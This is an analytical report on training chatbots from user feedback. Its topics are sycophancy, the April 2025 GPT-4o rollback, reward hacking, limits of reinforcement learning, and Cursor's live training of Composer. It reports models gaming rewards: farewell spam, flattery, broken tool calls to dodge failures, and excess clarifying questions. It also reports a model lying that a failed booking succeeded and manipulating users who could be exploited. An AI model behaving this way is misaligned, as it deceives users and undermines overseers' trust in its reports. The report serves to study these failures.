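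The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without serving its purpose. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. Training therefore rewarded farewells, even though users were responding to the whole conversation. The version with the larger weight said goodbye over and over to a user who was typing gibberish. One high-scoring reply greeted a user with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with about half as many questions, such as how else they could help.

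The training made answers more cheerful without making them longer, and users gave more hearts, especially in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But hearts look nearly useless for making a model more knowledgeable. This is consistent with what another Meta team, the one behind the AI characters on Instagram and WhatsApp, later decided, which was not to use classifiers of this kind as a direct reward.

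### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*). OpenAI said the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

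OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and described no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-based reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, report the simpler diagnosis that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

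The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release the version based on the users' response. After seeing how it behaved, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

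Users in the trial approved of a model that other users mocked within days. This may be because one flattering answer can pass for deserved praise, and the pattern becomes obvious only after several. Or perhaps the people who complain in public are not the people who press thumbs-up. The automatic use of approval had helped to cause the fault. Users' reactions then helped to correct it, but mainly because people at OpenAI read the complaints and worked out what they meant.

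The rollback was also only partial. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the version OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer can't always remove an unwanted behavior from a model without losing some of the skill it gained in the same update.

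### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

A model that flatters everyone gets caught quickly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a less visible outcome, in which the model treats most users properly but misleads a few. They started with a small safety-trained model, had it talk to simulated users, and repeatedly trained it on the conversations those users rated especially high or low.

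In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs again. The researchers designed 2% of these users to be gullible and to reward encouragement to give in, while the rest preferred sound advice. After training, the model encouraged the gullible users to give in and gave the others sensible advice.

A model rewarded for pleasing users earns the most by giving each user the response they prefer. Suppose 98% of users prefer sound advice, 2% prefer encouragement, and each gives +1 for the response they prefer and −1 for the other. Sound advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 per conversation, while encouragement for everyone earns −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart earns 1.00, and what people write about themselves usually gives it enough information to do this. The effect did not depend on telling the model outright that someone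 was gullible.

When users rate answers to their own questions, a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of individual users, because the question gives it information about the person who will judge the answer. A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that annotators share.

In another setting, the model learned to say that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying, but it began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training data didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's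 scores on public safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote their prompts so that some would reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do the same. But the harmful behaviour appeared even when few of the simulated users rewarded it, and it also appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

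### Can other rewards keep flattery in check?

One remedy is to combine rewards for approval with rewards for other qualities. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o suggests that this had been working until the balance shifted toward approval. In Meta's experiment, giving hearts less weight prevented the repeated goodbyes, but the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled.

However, Meta's method used each reward on a separate set of prompts, so it didn't measure the helpfulness of the answers it scored for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only among answers that already score high on helpfulness, so that an unwanted goodbye would gain nothing. They left this for later work.

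Shapira and colleagues calculate a more targeted correction, in which the developer subtracts a penalty of λ ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. For the bakers, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 58, or about 0.41. This exactly cancels the advantage that flattery had gained from the ratings, so the share of flattering answers stays at 20%. The penalty changes the rest of the model's behaviour less than any other way of preventing an increase. But it doesn't remove the original 20%, and it works only if the developer can tell which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. Shapira and colleagues don't try the penalty in training, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

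To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored its answers for sycophancy on conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the score as a reward in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early trials with real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones. These are large improvements, although a model may do unusually well on a measure that resembles its training reward.

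Anthropic looked for sycophancy in real chats from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and an automatic classifier found it in 9% of them. Willison (2026) quotes rates of 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Anthropic then added training data on relationship guidance. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships and also improved in other areas.

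In both cases, use of the product was valuable because it showed what people ask and where the model gives in to them, but the developer set the standard for a good answer. Growing demand supplies more conversations to learn from, but this evidence suggests that the developer should not judge the model's answers by users' approval.

### Would it help to wait?

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible because a baker who liked a flattering answer will no longer like it after signing the lease and learning about the rent. A developer who could ask the baker to rate the answer a year later would get a far better label for training.

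Such verdicts are hard to collect, so the usual substitute is to measure whether people come back. That measure would not have stopped the April update, because people came back more often after it. Cheng and colleagues' participants also wanted to return to the chatbot that had flattered them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who talked to ChatGPT for hours every day as it confirmed their delusions, and their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may just use chatbots more, but even then, frequent use is a poor sign that the chatbot is doing them good.

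Training on users' long-term reactions is also technically difficult. Han and colleagues warn that retention is hard to predict from individual answers. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps of a conversation but found it unstable. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for optimising long-term reactions improve. A delayed signal helps only when the delay lets the user find out whether the answer was right.

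### Tests before release, and pressure after it

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to hold back a model that behaved badly, even if users in a trial liked it. Its published results suggest that it kept the first part of the promise. It has since extended its tests to related problems. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, and reports that responses falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations became 65–80% less common. It then released its next model, GPT-5.1, while reporting that the standard version did slightly worse than the October update on its own tests for mental health and emotional reliance.

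Tests can miss a fault that affects few people. Public sycophancy benchmarks often failed to detect a problem in the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues had trained. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the scores were the same as before training. Live measurement covers what users encounter, but a random sample will contain few of the rare cases. OpenAI tests models on long, difficult conversations before release and also measures live use.

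Commercial pressure can also undo a remedy for sycophancy. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI then let customers choose a friendlier personality. People may reasonably want warmth, which is not the same as sycophancy. But a company that tracks its number of daily users still responds to approval, even if it has removed approval from the training reward.

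Outside measurements show less progress against sycophancy than the developers' own. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that average sycophancy scores rose modestly from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell almost back to the starting level, at 1.48, in generation 3.0. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study that retested a range of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references, but agreement with the user had increased. OpenAI and Anthropic used their own measures to compare new models with their immediate predecessors, so their results can be correct even if the longer trend is upward. Invented references may have declined while flattery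 grew because users have a reason to complain when they look up a reference that doesn't exist, but not when they are told their plan is excellent.

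## Can feedback teach a model what its corpus did not?

Suppose a programming library renames a function from `load_table` to `read_table`, and a model trained before the change keeps recommending the old name. A thumbs-down shows the model's developer only that the answer was bad. If 1,000 names are plausible, that rules out only one. A user who types "it's `read_table` now" supplies the missing fact. Running the code produces an error message that shows where the program failed and sometimes suggests the right name.

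Ordinary RLHF turns every reaction into a score, so it discards the correct name even when a user has typed it. Scores can change a model a great deal, but they do little to make an answer more likely if the model almost never gives it.

### What a score does to a rare answer

For a single prompt, RLHF with a drift penalty of λ aims to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

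where the first sum is the average reward and the second is the average drift. Many papers write λ as β. Giving answer y slightly more probability changes the total at the rate

$$r(y) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)} + 1\right)$$

At the optimum, this rate is the same for every answer. If it weren't, shifting probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would bring an improvement. Setting the rates equal and solving for π gives

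$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) has a short proof and credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues. The formula is the same for human ratings and automatic checks, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

Suppose the right answer has a reward of 5λ and all the others have zero. Training then multiplies the right answer's odds by e⁵, or about 148. If the model gave this answer 20% of the time before training, it will give it 97% of the time afterward. If the model never gave it, its probability will stay at zero, and if the model gave it once in a million times, it will give it about 1.5 times in 10,000, so users will still almost never see it.

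A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the formula rules no answer out completely. But the formula describes perfect training, in which every possible answer gets a score. In practice, the model learns from the answers it has written. With eight attempts per prompt, a one-in-a-million answer turns up for about one prompt in 125,000.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for all attempts at the same prompt. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from them, even though these are the problems it most needs to learn.

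### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Researchers have mostly studied this limit on mathematics and code problems, whose answers can be checked automatically. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 60%, the trained model does far better on a single attempt, but the original model still has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. So if training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up as k grows.

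*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, given many attempts at each problem, a model without reinforcement learning catches up with the trained version and usually overtakes it. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more before reinforcement learning than after it, given 128 attempts at each. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

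Lucky guesses don't explain this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found valid reasoning for 24. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions improved its results however many attempts it was given, so the new text had added abilities that rewards had not.

One early reply, from the ProRL project, was that reinforcement learning needs more time. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) tested this with high-school competition problems that small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. ProRL's long-trained model also did poorly on them. Newer models from the Qwen3 family did better, which the researchers attribute to training data closer to the test problems.

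Better evidence for new abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers built a puzzle in which they could check every step. The model must reduce a string of letters to a single target letter by making replacements, such as `dff` to `b`. They first trained a small model on single replacements, then rewarded it only for reaching the target. They limited its answers to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder strings one replacement at a time.

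Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine replacements, for example turning `bae` directly into `a` instead of first replacing `ae` with `c` and then `bc` with `a`. The steps in its earlier training did not include these shortcuts.

A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, used logic circuits at four levels of difficulty. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts. Before training, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that its training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

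Scores based on many attempts per problem can hide such gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had previously failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number within 256 attempts. The researchers attribute the losses to repeated training on problems that the model can already solve. A model that succeeds in one of eight attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256, so further practice can't improve that score, but it makes the model's solutions more alike. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, average first-attempt success on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

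Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Given 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved more problems on difficult tests than the original did. Their method can learn from all-failed groups because, unlike GRPO, it gives each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. The model therefore learns to avoid the wrong answers it has tried and shifts probability to others.

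### What the starting model has to bring

Several experiments show that a model can carry out each part of a solution and still be unable to learn the whole from rewards. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed when a problem needed both. But *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that trained models reused familiar steps in new combinations in a number game.

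*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. The experiment used two operations on five-digit numbers. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Qu prepared three small models differently, then trained them all the same way, rewarding them for solving sequences of two to four operations. The table shows first-attempt success before and after the reward training.

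| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

All three models could perform F and G almost perfectly after practising them separately, but only Gemma then learned from rewards to combine them. According to the training logs, this was because Gemma had a few successes to build on, having solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before the rewards began. A hundred worked examples gave the other two models a similar start.

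Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than repeat old solutions, but the model must sometimes succeed. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that when success is very rare, the number of scored answers needed for a significant improvement grows exponentially in the worst case.

What a model learned in pretraining also affects how much it gains from feedback on less artificial tasks. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters from scratch and tried reinforcement learning at different stages. After only four billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, and success within 32 attempts rose too. Gains on harder problems were smaller. Adding ten billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining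 corpus made them much larger, but making the model four times as big hardly increased them.

These experiments used small models and reliable checks. Automatic checks have also driven much of the recent progress of the strongest models. Users' ratings should be less effective at building new skills, since users can miss a rare success or reward a failure. The skills learned in these experiments were also new combinations of steps the models already knew. A model can't reliably work out a function's new name by combining known steps, though it may guess it.

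### More rounds, wider search and tools

A developer can repeat RLHF, each time measuring drift from the model the last round produced. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds equal one round with the penalty divided by k. In the earlier example, each additional round multiplies the right answer's odds by 148.

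| Probability at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 77% |
| Zero | zero | zero | zero |

Repetition can therefore make a very rare answer common if the reward scores it highly. It also magnifies the reward's mistakes, as repeated selection by users does. Fresh feedback between rounds can help, because people can then judge answers that were previously too rare to appear.

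Heavy use of a model is a kind of search. If a million people ask the same question, an answer the model gives one time in a million will appear once on average. But the developer learns from that answer only if the user who gets it recognises that it is right and is one of the few who rate answers.

Cai and colleagues found a much quicker way. They had a stronger model write solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of what a small model could solve, trained the small model on those solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher on average than for the original models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A few dozen worked solutions produced the gain, but the new methods came from the stronger model's text rather than from the rewards.

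Tools provide another way around the limit. A model that looks up the library's current documentation doesn't need to have seen `read_table` in training, because it becomes likely to use the name once it's in the prompt. Rewards can then teach the model when to look things up and how to use what it finds. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained on tasks that require finding information. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen.

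A model that searches the web still depends on someone having written about the topic, but it can also get information by running code. If a change to a library breaks `load_table`, a model that calls the function will get an error even if nobody has mentioned the change online. Models don't have this advantage in subjects like medicine, where they can't test a dose by running code.

### When the feedback contains the answer

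Researchers at Meta studied corrections before ChatGPT existed. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues asked paid workers what they would want from a chatbot with web access. The workers proposed 1,108 tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway or finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau. They then tried the tasks with several chatbots and judged every reply.

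A worker who disliked a reply explained what was wrong and identified the step at fault. If the chatbot had searched for the wrong thing, the worker wrote a better search query. If it had overlooked a useful passage in the results, the worker marked it. Otherwise the worker wrote a better reply. The chatbot then continued from the corrected step, so one mistake didn't spoil the rest of the conversation.

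Corrections to individual steps improved the chatbots more than comments or good-or-bad ratings of the final reply, though those helped too. Combining the corrections with ratings worked best. Retraining on a second round of conversations brought further gains. Feedback on models with about three billion parameters also helped one with 175 billion.

The improvement between rounds was modest. In the published data, workers found no fault with about 53% of replies in the first round and 56% in the second, although the second figure averages over models trained in several ways. The workers were also paid to diagnose errors and write corrections, whereas few ordinary users will rewrite a chatbot's search query.

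A comment alone can teach a model if the model can work out the correction from it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), Song, Chen and colleagues had a model answer a question, read a critique and answer again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange improved the second answer but hardly changed the first. This is a poor result for users, who want a good answer the first time.

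Their first remedy trains the model to produce the improved second answer from the original question alone. It has the model write a new answer, unlike the self-distillation method, which rescores an existing one. This can bypass the limit on ratings. A model that almost never writes `read_table` on its own will probably write it after a critique that mentions the name, and training can then teach it to give that answer without the critique.

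If two of eight first answers are correct, and all eight are correct after the critique, comparing the second answers with one another gives no signal because they are equally good. Song and colleagues therefore compare each second answer with the average first answer. Each one scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 above that average, so the model learns from all of them.

The second method trains the model to predict the critique, which teaches it to anticipate its own mistakes. Both methods beat ordinary reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. But an automated judge wrote the critiques, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from informative comments without measuring how often users write them.

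Feedback of this kind can teach a model something its corpus lacked. But the information has to come from someone who knows it, and the model can learn a false correction in the same way as a true one. A user who learned the new function name from the library's documentation is passing on information from public text. If people stop writing documentation, users will have fewer facts to pass on.

### A coding model that trains on its users every few hours

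Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, has published an unusually detailed account of training on live feedback. Its own model, Composer, edits files and runs commands for programmers. Developers usually train such models in simulated projects. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. In 2026 they therefore began training Composer on real sessions.

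Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software in the editor records how people respond, and Cursor converts those responses into rewards. It uses these to adjust all the model's parameters, tests whether the new version has become worse, and releases it if it passes. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed keeps nearly all the feedback relevant to the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and they need large batches to see any progress, which gives services with heavy traffic an advantage.

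Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. These are the company's own figures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates or margins of error. If the changes are relative and users previously kept 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82. That is a useful gain for a product with many users, but none of these measures shows that Composer learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Shorter waits may also explain some of the fall in complaints.

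Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to send broken tool calls, which are the requests it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls, so Composer learned to send them on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, trying a task with a 20% chance of success scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded example doesn't lower the score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

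The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged Composer from asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised. The share of edits kept can therefore mislead, just as CodeBuddy's acceptance rate could rise because it withheld suggestions.

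Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide than simulations do, so each attempt works like a bug report. The argument is plausible for broken tool calls, since a programmer notices when nothing happens, but it is less reassuring for faults that users can't see. In the second case, people at Cursor also had to notice the change and work out which part of the reward had caused it.

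The live experiment improved a model that had already learned to program. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* says that this version used the same unnamed pretrained model as Composer 1, with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Training after the pretraining stage used more computing power than pretraining itself. Most of that training took place before the live experiment, so it isn't evidence of what users' feedback can do.

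Cursor built its next model on a new base, Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company continued pretraining Kimi on a large dataset of mostly code. Reinforcement learning in simulated sessions then improved both the average result and the best of several attempts. Cursor takes this as a sign that the reinforcement learning did more than favour solutions the model already knew.

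Cursor also tested whether the extra pretraining mattered. It gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of extra pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted code after pretraining, the higher the reward it later reached.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes another model built on Kimi K2.5. To correct a specific mistake, Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the mistake occurred, and trains the model to act as if it had seen the hint. Cursor can turn users' reactions into a new version every five hours, but for its next big improvement it is working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch.

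## Have models improved independently of public text?

Models have become far more skilled since early 2025. Over the same period, Stack Overflow nearly stopped growing, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text spread to about a quarter of web pages. One measure of progress is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines. The best model scored 8% in the paper that introduced the exam (Phan and colleagues, 2025), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026.

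The last two months of that period alone brought large gains. The scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Test | Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 41.3% |

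The public web can't have changed much between September and November, so Anthropic must have done something differently.

The comparison with 2025 slightly overstates the newer models' improvement, because the early models had no tools. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% on *Humanity's Last Exam* without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a web page that reproduces Anthropic's results. Most of the rise remains even without tools. One of the tools was web search, so part of the score with tools depends on the public text available when the model answers. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site.

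In Nettasinghe and Zhao's scenario (h), skill also rises while the archive gets worse. But real scores could have risen the same way even if users' feedback had contributed nothing.

### Why the scores can't identify the cause

Developers keep old text. Common Crawl releases a new scrape of the web every month or two (Hugging Face, *FineWeb*), and the earlier ones remain available. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens built from 96 of these crawls. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a new model, still lists a multilingual collection of crawls from 2013 to April 2024.

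FineWeb contains about 156 billion usable tokens per crawl. If a year brings ten crawls, a developer who missed a year of crawls would have 15 trillion tokens instead of about 16.6 trillion. By a rough calculation using the Chinchilla law, with β at 0.28, that would raise the part of the model's loss that depends on data by about 3%. The harm to general skill would probably be smaller still, since successive crawls repeat many of the same pages, but the model could do far worse on questions about that year.

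Developers can't easily drop old text from their training data. *TiC-LM* (2025) trained models on 114 Common Crawl releases, one at a time, in the order they came out. Models that trained only on the newest release got much worse at predicting the older ones, and they had to keep training on old text to retain it. As long as developers keep the old text, a decline in the web would affect a model only through the newest part of its training data.

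Scores can also rise because the training data more closely resembles the test. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the model on public items from both halves of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1. It then reported results on a separate set it had not trained on. That is a legitimate way to test a model, but practice on similar puzzles raises the score without necessarily making the model better at anything else.

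### What developers disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each new general-purpose model. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers must state on the official form whether they used a source, but not how much they used it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the level of detail is meant to protect trade secrets. The table draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

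| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own crawl | about March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | up to January 2025 |
| Data from users | interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex | chats and coding sessions, if users allow it or send feedback | data from Google's products, such as chats with Gemini Apps |
| AI-written data | from GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and specialised models | from language models, some unreleased | from Gemini 3 models and possibly internal ones |
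| Data from staff or hired people | professionals' examples of real-world work | employees' use of internal models | datasets from Google's workforce |

None of the three gives any source's share of the data or computing power, or compares results with and without a source. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review of these documents, found that most developers name Common Crawl without saying which releases they used, and that none lists the websites it crawled itself. AIAL has since found 80 summaries, but its *GPAI Training Transparency* page lists another 46 models that AIAL thinks should have one. Nobody outside the companies can therefore determine how much each possible cause contributed to the rise from 8% to 74.2%, though experiments can show what each one can do.

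### Choosing better text

A developer's corpus can improve while the average quality of the web falls. Suppose the web has 100 pages, 20 of them good, and then gains another 100, 10 of them good. The share of good pages falls from 20% to 15%, but a developer who keeps only the good pages now has 30 instead of 20. Nettasinghe and Zhao's equations don't account for this filtering, because they use the archive's average quality.

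Penedo and colleagues tested how much selecting data improves a model. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in their data, using the same amount of text each time and averaging results over two random samples. Basic filters for spam, repetition and adult content raised test scores, and so did a more careful method of extracting text from web pages, which left out more of the menus. On one test, the most useful extra rule was to drop lines that didn't end in punctuation, though this removed about 30% of the tokens.

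The largest gains in knowledge and reasoning came from a program that rated pages for educational value. It kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, and models trained on that selection did far better on tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

Mohri and colleagues' finding that larger models did better on raw text seems to contradict this. Training length may explain the difference. Filtering helps a model that trains on a limited amount of text, but a model that goes over its corpus many times runs out of new things to learn if filtering has left little text. The largest models are probably closer to the second case, so I don't expect increasingly strict filters to explain much of the recent progress. In any case, filtering only makes better use of what people have already put online.

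### Automatic checks and more computation

With a verifiable reward, a program replaces the judge. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the program checks each one, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the task is to remove duplicates from a Python list and keep the order, a test can supply 3, 1, 3, 2 and require 3, 1, 2. The answer that earned a sincere "thanks" usually fails this test by returning 1, 2, 3. But someone had to think of testing an unsorted list, which the user had not done.

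In Khatri and colleagues' experiment, a model improved on a fixed set of mathematics problems without new web pages or users' reactions. This is about as close as research gets to improvement without new text. But the model's ability to understand the problems came from pretraining, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that the pretraining text affects how much the checks can add.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* confirms that the model was trained with reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, but doesn't give amounts. Cursor is unusually open about scale, and reported using more computing power on Composer 1.5 after pretraining than during it.

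Computing power is the hardest cause to separate from the others because they all use it. More computing power allows a larger model, more passes over the same text, more attempts at each problem or more synthetic data. Any of these can improve a model even if its public training text stays the same.

Checks also work well only for tasks with a definite result, such as code, mathematics and some laboratory or office work. They work badly for tasks like advising a friend about a quarrel, which may be why the scores above have risen so much faster than any measure of good judgment.

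### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly have one model write training material for another. Typically, a strong model answers a large set of prompts, a filter removes bad answers, and a second model learns to imitate the rest. *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, traces the growth of these collections. Alpaca, an early one from 2023, had 52,000 examples and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens, a thousand times as many but still less than a thousandth of FineWeb. Developers can also use synthetic text in pretraining, but they don't disclose how much.

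In simple imitation, the student practises only on the teacher's text, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. If it makes an odd choice early in a long answer, everything that follows is unfamiliar. In a simplified analysis that Lambert cites, the accumulated error can grow with the square of the length, so an answer ten times as long could accumulate a hundred times as much error. Letting the student write and having the teacher score each token reduces that growth to roughly tenfold. Lambert warns that for language models this is an analogy and not a guarantee, but many recent models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, use some version of the method.

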